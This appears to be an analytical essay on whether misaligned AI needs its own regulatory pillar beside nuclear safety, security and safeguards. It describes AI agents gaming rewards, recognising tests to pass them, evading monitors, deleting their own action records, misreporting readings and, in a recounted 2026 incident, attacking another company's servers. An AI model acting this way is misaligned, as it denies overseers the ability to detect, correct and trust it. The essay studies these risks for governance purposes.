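In the small state with the old passwords, every declaration was true, but nobody found the fault because nobody was responsible for finding out what the model had learned to do. The government could have given that job to a safety engineer, or it could have set up a fourth branch of oversight, beside safety, security and safeguards, with staff who specialize in the goals of AI systems. Whether misaligned AI deserves its own pillar depends on the criteria for one.

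### What makes a pillar

Suppose the operator of a nuclear plant cannot find 8 kg of its plutonium. If the plutonium has collected in the pipes, the danger is an accidental chain reaction, and the operator's engineers have to clean the pipes. If a worker has taken it, the guards have failed and the police have to look for a thief. If the government has taken it for a weapon, neither the engineers nor the police are likely to report it, so international inspectors have to discover it.

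The same missing plutonium belongs to a different pillar in each case because the source of harm is different. The duty-holder, the method, and the kind of evidence that would convince an outsider that the danger is under control all change with the source of harm.

| Pillar | Source of harm | Duty-holder | Main method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Natural events, failed equipment and honest mistakes | The operator | Overlapping layers of protection | Analysis showing that the plant would survive a design basis accident |
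| Security | People who commit criminal or intentional unauthorized acts | The operator, and the state against stronger attackers | Guards, barriers, vetting and limited access | Mock attacks |
| Safeguards | A state that diverts material | The state, which has to declare its material | Accounts, inspections, seals and cameras | Agreement between the declaration and what inspectors measure |

*A Systems-theoretic Framing For An Integrated Nuclear Energy Safety, Safeguards, And Security* (Williams and Cipiti, 2021) makes similar distinctions, but other specialists do not always follow them. *3S Framework* (Finch, 2012) puts theft under safeguards with diversion, presumably because the same accounts can reveal both.

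The evidence column is probably the least settled. *The Meaning of Risk for Safety, Security, and Safeguards* (Kovacic, Parada and colleagues, 2024) examines what "risk" means in each discipline and how reactor designers could find common terms for it.

The operator has the main responsibility for both safety and security, so a pillar need not differ from the others in every respect. But there seems to be little reason to add one unless the existing pillars deal badly with some source of harm.

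### How misaligned AI measures up

Misaligned AI clearly has its own source of harm. Nuclear material does not act on purpose, but an AI system with an unintended goal is both the thing being regulated and the source of the purposeful behaviour that does the damage. Such a system could detect monitoring and act to evade it, which plutonium cannot do.

The duty-holder is less distinctive. It would be the developer, who can retrain the model, but the developer would also be responsible if misaligned AI were treated as a safety problem. A fourth pillar would add a duty to find out which goals a system has learned, on top of the duty to limit the damage it can do.

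That duty could continue after a system escaped. The IAEA glossary defines the operator of a lost radioactive source, or of a satellite falling back to Earth, as whoever was responsible for it before losing control. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer responsible for an escaped copy of its system, even if it could no longer stop it.

The argument about method relies on three tools: testing a system's goals, examining its internal workings, and keeping the ability to stop it. A hypothetical hospital illustrates what each would involve.

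A hospital group uses an AI agent to manage its waiting list for operations. The group wants to treat patients sooner, but the developer trained the agent by rewarding shorter lists. The hospital's rules allow the agent to remove a patient who misses three phone calls. The agent has learned to shorten the list by ringing at five in the morning, when most people are asleep.

A safety inspector confirms that the phones work and that the software records every call correctly. A security inspector finds no intruder and confirms that the agent used only its own permissions. A safeguards inspector finds one agent running on one server, as the hospital declared.

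A fourth inspector asks what the agent is trying to achieve. She gives it a list of invented patients who answer only in the evening, and it calls them then. She can't conclude much from this without knowing whether the agent recognized that the patients were invented, so she examines the model's internal activity for signs that it did. Then, halfway through the agent's calls, she orders it to stop and checks that no more go out, including calls it had already scheduled in another program.

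These tools all have some counterpart in nuclear work. Engineers test pumps, which do not recognize a test; security officers vet guards, whose minds nobody can read; and operators use control rods to shut down reactors, which do not try to keep running. The tools are therefore not wholly outside the existing pillars, but those pillars lack versions made for a regulated object that may respond to them.

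This also affects the evidence. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it never recognizes one, 300 tests have about a 95% chance of revealing the problem at least once. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, the chance falls to 26%. In general, the chance is

1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *r*)]<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *p* is the rate of misbehaviour, *r* is the probability that the model recognizes a test, and *n* is the number of tests. If *r* is 1, no number of tests will reveal anything. A regulator would then need evidence of another kind, such as an understanding of how the model works inside.

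Misaligned AI meets these criteria about as well as security does, which also shares its main duty-holder with safety. But the first three inspectors' tests were rather narrow. A safety engineer using Leveson's method would start with patients who miss their operations, and might well find the early calls without a fourth inspector.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Some AI developers already separate misalignment from other risks when they plan their defences. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its illustrative case is AI that equals or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper covers only harm serious enough to affect humanity as a whole. It groups risks by which defences would work, so the groups depend partly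 on who the adversary is, if there is one.

In *misuse*, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets a model's help to attack critical infrastructure. *Misalignment* occurs when the AI system itself is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. For example, a model might give confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass checks.

*Mistakes* involve no adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid may overload a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. *Structural risks* come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm.

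Misuse corresponds roughly to nuclear security and mistakes to nuclear safety. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce them drastically when there is no adversary. They evidently do not expect such engineering to be enough for misalignment, which counts against treating misalignment as just another safety problem.

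Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, to include a model that has learned a harmful bias as a kind of instinct and one whose training has convinced it that a harmful action is good. An AI system can therefore be an adversary in their sense without malice or concealment.

They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. One is to train the model to pursue the intended goal. This is difficult when the model is more capable than the people judging its work, so they suggest having two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other should expose it.

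The other line of defence assumes that the training has failed. It treats the model as an "untrusted insider" and relies on access controls, records and monitoring, so it is essentially security. Shah and colleagues caution developers about combining the two. If a developer trains the model on what the monitor catches, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. A security officer with no knowledge of training might not foresee this, which is a good reason to have alignment specialists.

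The plan also describes four arguments that a developer could make in a safety case:

- The model is unable to cause severe harm.
- Supervisors would notice harmful behaviour and correct it in time.
- The training process gave the model an incentive to pursue the intended goal.
- Researchers understand the model well enough to certify that its outputs are safe.

A nuclear regulator would find the first two arguments familiar but the third new, since nobody argues that a reactor is safe because of the incentives it had during construction. In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought that the argument from inability might soon stop applying, and that researchers were far from being able to make the argument from understanding.

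They write that their four areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and do not cover everything. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They recommend using the defences for both in such cases. A developer can do this fairly easily, but two inspectorates would also have to agree on which of them was in charge.

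### The European Union's list of risks

European regulators list loss of control as a separate risk. The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with their obligations under its AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code must always assess all four.

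The code lists misalignment among the possible causes of loss of control, along with deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Of the code's four risks, loss of control is the most closely tied to the model's own behaviour, because the other three mostly concern what people could do with a model's help.

But the code puts it under the same system of rules as the other three risks. The same developer assesses all four through the same process, takes safety and security measures against them, and reports to the same European AI Office. The code's general rules for evaluating models even include some of the fourth inspector's tools. Evaluators must minimize the risk that a model deceives them, for example by deliberately scoring low. They should also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity and chains of thought.

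The code also has a partial equivalent of nuclear accountancy, though it puts this under security. Developers must keep a register of all devices and locations where they store the weights of unreleased models.

Neither DeepMind's paper nor the European code explicitly proposes a fourth pillar, but the way each classifies risks supports the idea. DeepMind's classification supports it more strongly because it separates risks by the defences they need, much as the nuclear pillars do. The European code names loss of control as a distinct risk but keeps it under the heading of safety and security, so its support is weaker.

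### Earlier proposals in the nuclear field

Nuclear specialists call safety, security and safeguards the "three S's", or 3S, and much of their recent work tries to bring the three closer together. Williams and Lawrence (2024), in *Nuclear Security, Safety, and Safeguards (3S)*, describe a February 2024 workshop in New Mexico where the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management looked for engineering solutions to integrate them in advanced reactors. Mersin University's recent *Introducing a New Concept in the Nuclear Field* proposes "safecurity", a combined approach to safety and security intended to ensure that neither compromises the other.

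Liability is the nearest thing to a fourth pillar in nuclear law. The foreword to the Nuclear Energy Agency's textbook *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022) refers to a "safety, security, safeguards and liability model". Liability concerns who compensates victims after harm has occurred, so it has no source of harm of its own. Lawyers presumably count it because it has its own treaties. A subject can therefore gain a recognized place in nuclear law without meeting all the criteria for a pillar.

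When diplomats have argued over a "fourth pillar", they have meant a fourth pillar of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, alongside disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. In July 2009, the British government declared that nuclear security "must become the fourth pillar", according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Gordon Brown announces Road to 2010 plan* (2009). The government wanted to keep nuclear material from terrorists and hostile states. The Cabinet Office hoped to build an international consensus for the change, and Britain offered security assistance to any country that wanted it.

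Other governments accepted part of the idea. At the first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, they declared nuclear security a shared objective alongside the treaty's three goals, as the lawyer Jonathan Herbach recounts in *Reinforcing the Three Pillars* (2015). Herbach saw security as supporting the three existing pillars, so he did not think it should be a fourth.

Bunn (2014), in *Nuclear Security is the Foundation for the Three Pillars*, had made much the same argument. States will not give up all their nuclear weapons if they think others might suddenly obtain stolen ones. Nuclear power will struggle to win public support unless its sites seem secure. And non-proliferation cannot be reliable if a terrorist group could acquire a smuggled weapon overnight. These are scholars' reasons, and governments may have had their own reasons for keeping three pillars.

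According to a commentary from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, US diplomats invented the phrase "three pillars" in the 1980s because some delegations wanted to discuss only disarmament, and the diplomats wanted more attention for non-proliferation. The commentary calls the scheme "ahistorical and arbitrary". If that account is right, governments could call misaligned AI a pillar to draw attention to it, whether or not it meets the criteria. They would still need reason to think the change would do more good than harm.

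### Gaps, weak methods and divided duty

Adding a fourth pillar raises the number of boundaries from three to six, because each pair of pillars shares one. At any of these boundaries, each inspector may assume that the other is dealing with a problem, or one inspector's remedy may interfere with the other's. Forrest, Reinhardt and colleagues, in *A 3S Risk Assessment Approach for Nuclear Power*, warn that treating safety, security and safeguards independently is inefficient at best, and at worst may increase the overall risk because the measures are incompatible.

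It is less clear how often this happens. In *Analysis of the 3S Concept*, Mladineo, Frazar and colleagues (2014) wanted specialists to stop discussing integration in the abstract and study particular conflicts together. They reported that no forum for this had yet taken place, and began by evaluating some hypothetical events themselves.

With four pillars, the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen to several inspectorates. Security inspectors might have handled the flaws in OpenAI's package server, safety inspectors the decision to let the test continue, and the new alignment inspectors the rewards for cheating. OpenAI's staff failed to connect such facts within a single company, and separate inspectorates could be even worse at connecting them.

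A separate pillar for alignment might also weaken protection against misuse. A model that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to someone trying to build a weapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches need not. An inspectorate that looked only at alignment could approve a technique that increases the misuse risk security inspectors have to manage.

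Supporters of a fourth pillar can reply that the existing pillars already have a gap. The IAEA's definitions of a threat and an insider cover only people, and a safety inspector may check an AI system's equipment without examining its goals. One more boundary may be acceptable if it makes somebody responsible for examining those goals. This reply is convincing where nobody else does so, but less so where developers follow the European code and must already assess loss of control.

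A more serious difficulty is that the methods are immature. An alignment regulator could not yet say what result would prove that a model has the right goals, whereas a nuclear regulator can ask whether a plant would survive a specified accident. Shah and colleagues hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will expose models that only appear aligned, show whether a model's explanations match its reasoning, and help people supervise it. In 2025 they called the field "still quite nascent" and wrote that it had not yet enabled these uses.

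The hospital inspector might therefore be unable to tell whether the agent had recognized that her patients were invented. If she approved it anyway, the hospital might trust the agent more, which would leave patients worse off than if she had never come.

Nuclear security also started with crude methods, and its mock attacks improved after the regulator took them more seriously. A new alignment inspectorate might give researchers a reason to develop better tests. But a weak mock attack can still reveal a hole in a fence, whereas a weak alignment test can make a model look safe if the model detects the test and behaves differently during it. An inspectorate that started now would need to be free, as safeguards inspectors are, to report that it could not tell whether a model was safe, and a developer could not treat that answer as approval.

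Developers might also start to treat alignment as the inspectors' job. A fourth pillar could prevent this as nuclear licensing does, by requiring developers to produce evidence about their models' goals and inspectors to check it.

This would keep the legal duty with the company but would not settle who does the work inside it. The security team may assume the alignment team has dealt with a problem, and the alignment team may assume the monitors will catch whatever it missed. The company would have to make one manager answerable for both teams.

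### A shared function across three pillars

A weaker option is to keep three pillars and have them share a single team that tests the goals of AI systems. The team would relate to these pillars much as Bunn and Herbach think nuclear security relates to the pillars of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Suppose the team discovers that a model sometimes reports unfinished tasks as finished. The safety inspectors then require independent readings wherever a false report could hurt someone. The security planners add false reports to their design basis threat for AI agents. The safeguards inspectors check whether the developer already knew about the problem and left it out of its declaration.

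The team still has a boundary with each pillar, so this arrangement does not reduce the number of boundaries, but it makes conflicts less likely because the team supplies findings and does not issue orders. It also suits the current state of the methods, because a team can usefully report a suspicion long before anyone can set a pass mark in law.

But a team without authority is easy to ignore. One of OpenAI's internal teams noticed the agents' message board in late May 2026, but testing continued for weeks. A shared team's findings could also be ignored if each pillar left them for another to act on. A full pillar could refuse permission itself, but it would have to justify the refusal to a developer with a great deal of money at stake. That would require better tests than researchers can yet offer.

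## The case against starting from the nuclear scheme

Critics can argue that nuclear safety, security and safeguards are the wrong place to start because their concepts need so much alteration to fit misaligned AI. Martin and Mercer replaced "person" with "entity" in the definition of an insider. A design basis threat for an AI agent has to leave out weapons, and inspectors have to count chips because nothing goes missing when a model is copied.

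The best reason not to start from the nuclear scheme is that its rules rest on assumptions nobody wrote down, because they always hold at a nuclear plant. The two-person rule, for example, assumes that two workers are unlikely to share the same fault. Two copies of one model are likely to share faults, so a regulator who applied the rule to them would have little protection without knowing it. Someone would have to search every borrowed rule for such assumptions, and could easily miss one. A regulator who began by describing what AI systems do would have noted early on that they can be copied exactly.

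Most published criticism of the nuclear comparison makes a different case, which is that AI spreads too easily and has too many uses.

### Objections about spread and general use

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a commentary for the British think tank Chatham House, that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI. A nuclear weapon requires special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A country that cannot get them cannot build the weapon, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI, by contrast, is mostly software, and developers increasingly design it for use throughout society. Afina and Lewis consider AI difficult, if not impossible, to contain, especially as more developers release their models openly.

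They also wrote, in June 2023, that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. The incidents of 2026 did limited harm and do not prove such a risk, but they showed that AI agents can break out of a test and attack another company.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that AI resembles nuclear technology in one way, since both need scarce physical inputs. The United States and China together control more than two thirds of the computing power for AI. But a nuclear power station can operate without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so an agreement can allow the power station and forbid those two processes. AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Governments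 also have less direct control over AI than over nuclear technology. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so a state that cannot get the best model can still do a great deal with the next best. The commentary describes the non-proliferation system as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. In AI, advanced chips are the closest equivalent, since a few firms dominate their production, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their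 own.

Rafael Grossi, the Director General of the IAEA, also has doubts. He told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He thought the world of algorithms was so complex that it was almost impossible to cover what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put all that in one sack and pretend to govern it. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, in which officials would work with the leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees.

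Grossi knows better than most what an international inspectorate can do, so his doubts carry some weight. But he compared this work with companies to the IAEA's work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, so he was not rejecting nuclear experience altogether. He was also a candidate for UN secretary-general, as РИА Новости's *Гросси заявил, что при избрании генсеком ООН будет вести диалог со всеми* (2026) reported the next day. Russia, China and the United States can each veto a candidate, which may have discouraged him from proposing to police their AI companies. Another candidate took the opposite position in September, calling for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

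### Whether the regulated object acts

Objections about spread and general use would apply even if no AI system ever pursued an unintended goal. For example, copies of a program that only recognizes faces in photographs could reach every police force in the world, and no treaty could get them back, but the program would never work against its users.

Suppose a government keeps a single AI model on one computer inside a dam. The model only operates the sluices, nobody can copy it, and no other country can build one. But the operators switch it off whenever the water is high, which lowers its score in training, so it may have learned to report a lower water level than the true one.

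The second case is the one that poses a problem for the nuclear scheme, which was built for inert material. Klyman and Piliero come close to this point when they list AI's ability to resemble human intelligence as one of its differences from nuclear weapons, but they do not build an argument on it.

Most of the alternatives that critics prefer share a weakness with the nuclear scheme, because they were not designed for technology that might try to evade oversight. Afina and Lewis suggest learning from the US Food and Drug Administration, which could inspire a staged release of AI products with audits and risk assessments. They also mention the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food and the International Telecommunication Union, whose radio rules governments revise regularly. AI Frontiers adds civil aviation and the law of the sea. These bodies and rules handle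 general-purpose or fast-changing technology better than non-proliferation does. But drug trials and aircraft inspections do not have to account for a product that recognizes a test and behaves better during it, or looks for gaps in the inspection schedule. A drug regulator who took over AI would therefore have to rethink testing, just as a nuclear regulator would.

Klyman and Piliero favour agreements that limit what states do rather than what they own. Under the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, each navy kept its ships but accepted limits on dangerous manoeuvres and had to give notice of them. A similar agreement could require governments to report AI incidents or the start of large training runs. Such an agreement would be useful whatever caused an incident, though a misaligned agent is less likely than a naval captain to follow a government's orders.

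*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the first years of nuclear technology, when scientists and governments debated how to control it. Others adapt strategic ideas such as deterrence, or use nuclear treaties and the IAEA as models for international agreements. A newer group looks at how national regulators keep nuclear power safe.

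Much of the criticism Hatz reports concerns an "IAEA for AI". Scholars point to the IAEA's own difficulties with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development and the importance of private companies. They also note that governments do not agree about the risks of AI the way they agreed about the risks of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz finds the work on national safety regulation "quite optimistic" by contrast. She included only works that make recommendations for AI and engage with a nuclear case or theory, so her sample probably overrepresents people who find the comparison useful.

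Her list of the main differences does not include the possibility that an AI system might act against its overseers. Her objections are strongest against safeguards, which depend on knowing where the material is. Someone could accept all her objections, give up on safeguards for AI, and still use nuclear safety or security to deal with the model in the dam.

### Dangerous material that copies itself

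Laboratories that study dangerous viruses and bacteria may be a better starting point, because pathogens do act. They copy themselves, evolve and sometimes escape. Yet oversight of this research falls into just two related categories, biosafety and biosecurity, as Enemark describes.

The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) defines biosafety as the principles, technologies and practices of containment that prevent "unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release". In WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), biosecurity covers the protection and control of biological material, and of the knowledge and equipment for handling it, against unauthorized access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion and release.

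Enemark writes that laboratories have practised biosafety for decades, whereas biosecurity is relatively new and arose mainly from fears of deliberate misuse. Specialists therefore added biosecurity because they had come to see people differently, much as the rise of terrorism changed their view of radioactive sources. Biosafety already covered the microbes' own activity.

A 2004 virus escape in Beijing shows how much biosafety can cover. Researchers at a virology institute caught SARS, a severe lung disease, apparently because staff had not properly killed a batch of the virus before using it in a less secure laboratory. One researcher infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. Nine people fell ill. An inventory of the laboratory's samples would not have revealed the escape, because the virus had multiplied outside while the original stock remained in place, just as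 copying an AI model leaves the original in place. Health officials ended the outbreak by isolating patients and tracing their contacts.

Epidemiologists have a measure for this kind of spread. The basic reproduction number, *R*<sub>0</sub>, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is 3, one case leads to about 243 new cases in the fifth generation. If isolation prevents three quarters of these infections, the number falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. In general, officials have to prevent more than

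1 − 1/*R*<sub>0</sub>

of infections, which is two thirds in this example. The number works much like *k* in a nuclear reactor. Similar arithmetic could apply to an AI system that copied itself from server to server, provided that defenders could find and delete copies at a steady rate.

Self-copying and escape therefore do not require a new pillar. Microbes also replicate and can escape, and laboratories manage them with two categories, biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety covers what the pathogen does, which gives some support to treating misaligned AI as a safety problem.

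WHO's vocabulary also fits the Hugging Face incident better than the IAEA's in one respect. WHO's 2024 guidance defines an accident to include a "negligence-caused occurrence" that results in unauthorized access, while the IAEA glossary lists unauthorized acts under intentional causes. A regulator who adapted WHO's definition could call the attack an accident, whatever the agents intended, because OpenAI had neglected its safeguards. The fit is still imperfect, because WHO is concerned with people who gain access to dangerous material, and in this incident the agents were themselves the dangerous material and gained access to somebody else's property.

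The absence of a third pillar for states is less reassuring, because two categories can be enough to classify the dangers of pathogens without anybody checking whether a government is telling the truth. WHO includes diversion under biosecurity, which most directly concerns laboratories and national authorities, and Klyman and Piliero point out that no global agency carries out inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for years. The leak was a failure of biosafety, but foreign governments needed inspectors to find out what the laboratory was doing.

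### A pathogen does not study its guards

Pathogens evolve in response to defences but do not anticipate them. Suppose one in 100 million bacteria resists a certain drug. In an infection of a billion bacteria, about ten will survive treatment and can multiply. If resistance to a second drug is equally rare and arises independently, the chance that any of the billion resists both is only about one in ten million. This is partly why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. The calculation works because a bacterium cannot use its exposure to one drug to work out how to resist another.

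An AI agent can use what it learns at one barrier to prepare for the next, or can read about both beforehand. The agents that attacked Hugging Face read a published paper about their test and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version did not contain. Evolution cannot prepare for a barrier in advance, though a few bacteria may by luck resist a drug that nobody has used yet.

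Testing is also simpler with microbes than with AI. A laboratory can try a disinfectant on one sample and expect much the same result with the rest of the stock, because bacteria do not recognize a test and behave differently during it.

Evolution can still produce something that looks like deception in an organism that has no knowledge of the test it evades. In Eritrea, malaria parasites that lacked the protein detected by common rapid tests became widespread. Patients who carried them tested negative, so they were less likely to get treatment and more likely to pass the parasites on. Training could produce an evasive AI model in a similar way, if developers repeatedly discarded the versions their monitor caught and kept the ones it missed.

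Eritrea responded by switching to another kind of test, and AI developers could likewise replace a monitor that their models had learned to evade. Replacement works best when the adaptation takes months or years. If an agent works out how a monitor operates within a single task, its developer has much less time to replace the monitor. Biosafety is therefore a good guide to models that copy themselves and to faults that build up over many rounds of training, but a poorer guide to agents that plan around particular defences.

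### The nuclear scheme as a checklist

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can accept most of this criticism and still find the scheme useful. Hatz argues that scholars use nuclear history for several purposes that do not require AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. They use it as a shared language for talking about strategy, to warn against approaches that failed, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

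The warnings are the easiest to defend, because they don't depend on whether software resembles uranium. In 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international organization would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A plan for AI that locked in one country's lead would probably meet the same objection. A second warning, from another of the works, is that an AI developer should not put off safety work until the last moment in the belief that secrecy will hold its rivals back. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

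Hatz adds that we can learn even from a nuclear rule that would fail for AI, by finding out why it would fail. The two-person rule is one such rule.

The three pillars could serve as a checklist. For example, a port that uses an AI agent to direct its cranes might hire an inspector with a nuclear background, who goes through familiar questions.

| Pillar | The inspector's question | What she finds |
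|---|---|---|
| Safety | What is the worst accident the port must survive, and what would limit the damage? | Two cranes could collide, and the only brake is in software that the agent can change |
| Security | Who or what already has access, and to what? | The agent's account also opens the customs database |
| Safeguards | If the port's reports were false, how would an outsider find out? | Only the port's own managers see the incident records |

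The port can fix all three problems without adopting any nuclear rule. It can fit a mechanical brake, cut off the agent's access to the customs database, and send the records to an outside body. The inspector also did not have to decide which pillar the agent belonged to.

AI Frontiers warns that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time and energy away from more practical solutions. That could be a serious problem if governments tried to copy the agency, since the negotiations alone might take years. But it is a weak objection to a list of questions that an inspector can go through in a day.

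Unwritten assumptions are still a danger, however. The inspector's list would not prompt her to ask whether the agent behaves differently when it recognizes an inspection, because nobody needed to ask that about a reactor. A biosafety officer might usefully ask whether the agent can copy itself and how the port would destroy every copy, but would have no more reason to ask about its behavior during inspections. The critics would rather start from a description of what AI systems do, and the inspector could take the missing question from that description and add it to her list.

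## Where the views divide: intention and response to defences

People who call misaligned AI a safety problem and people who call it a security problem disagree mainly about two questions. The first is whether an AI system can act intentionally. The IAEA defines security largely in terms of intentional acts, so a system that cannot have intentions falls mostly outside the definition. The second is whether adding a defence changes an AI system's failures. Safety engineers usually assume in their calculations that it does not.

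### Whether an AI system can act intentionally

In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to answer the first question without settling what goes on inside a machine. His example was a chess player trying to predict a computer opponent's next move. The player could calculate what the circuits will do (the *physical stance*) or work through the program (the *design stance*), but neither is practical against a good program. It works better to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will choose a sensible move, which Dennett called the *intentional stance*.

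On Dennett's account, a system has intentions in the sense that matters if assuming so helps predict its behaviour. Lancaster University's teaching page *The Intentional Stance* explains that whether the system "really" has them is not the issue. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the stance is also the best available tool for explaining language models. Programmers usually understand ordinary software through what they designed it to do, which is harder when the behaviour comes from training.

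The test may be too easy to pass. Bennett considers a thermostat that closes its switch at noon in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. One could say that it perceived a temperature below 65 degrees, wanted 65 degrees and thought that closing the switch would help. Bennett looks for a unity in the behaviour that a mechanical description would miss. An animal shows such unity when it seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals. A thermostat presumably does not, because one mechanism explains everything it does.

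The OpenAI agents of July 2026 meet Bennett's condition fairly well. Their attacks on the exercises, the records and Hugging Face's servers had little in common except that each might have helped them pass a test. The intentional stance also explains the effort they spent on a scoring check that did not exist, since they acted as if it did.

Dennett's account supports the security view, because a planner who writes a design basis threat already asks what a capable opponent would do next. But the account is useful only to the extent that it predicts behaviour accurately. No simple assumption about GPT-5.5's goals would have predicted its inconsistent treatment of the founder who was hiding a payment.

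### A definition that investigators can test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention more exactly. Suppose an agent took one action when it could have taken another. The agent intended an outcome of the first action if the second would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to produce that outcome too.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would.

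In symbols, the agent intended the outcome if

E[*U* | chosen action] ≤ E[*U* | other action, outcome guaranteed],

where *U* measures how well things go for the agent and E is the average over whatever is uncertain. An agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone, so the guarantee can cover a set of outcomes. The set must contain nothing superfluous, which keeps side effects out.

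A hypothetical case shows how the definition applies to an AI agent. An accounting firm tells an agent to back up the firm's files overnight, but the disk is full. The agent deletes the largest folder, which holds the records of the agent's own actions, and completes the backup. Suppose the agent gains 10 points for completing the backup and loses 1 for deleting a folder. It then earns 9 points if it deletes the folder and 0 if it leaves the folder alone.

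If the disk had enough space anyway, leaving the folder alone would earn 10 points, which is at least as good as 9, so the agent intended to free the space. If the records were certain to disappear but the disk stayed full, leaving the folder alone would still earn 0, so the agent did not intend to destroy the records.

Even so, the deletion might count as a security matter, because an unauthorized act can be intentional without being malicious. Propping open a locked door is such an act, and it counts as a security matter. Ward and colleagues distinguish the purpose of an act from whether the act itself is intentional, and their definition covers only the purpose.

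The result is different if the agent deletes the records to hide something that would make the firm stop it. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. They count the resistance as intended because it is a means to fetching the coffee. An agent can therefore intend to defeat a defence without being hostile to the people who built it. Applying their account means sorting cases into safety or security one at a time, and it favours security whenever getting past the defence is part of the agent's plan.

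Investigators cannot read a model's preferences directly, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test. The investigator brings about the outcome the agent may intend and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues told the language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped steering the conversation towards the word when the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept doing so when the user had mentioned an apple.

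The behavioural test for intention can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may instead have changed what the model understood, or how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. The test is certain to match the original definition only if the agent responds in the best possible way to every change, and it is unclear how far language models do this.

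### Intention in law

Courts often have to infer what somebody intended, and they also deal with companies, which have no minds. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, apply both kinds of experience to AI. They worry that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using programs that have none.

They propose two remedies. A court could presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could hold the people who designed, trained and used the program to an objective standard, such as reasonable care. They see little reason to give AI the protection that people get when a court considers what they actually had in mind, because a program has no liberty to lose. That protection exists mainly for the sake of human liberty, since people who feared punishment for honest mistakes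 might not dare to speak.

Ayres and Balkin's approach favours the safety view. They always assign responsibility to people, and when a language model generates false claims that someone committed crimes, they compare it to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. They divide the duty among the company that trains a model, the one that adapts it and the one that offers it to the public.

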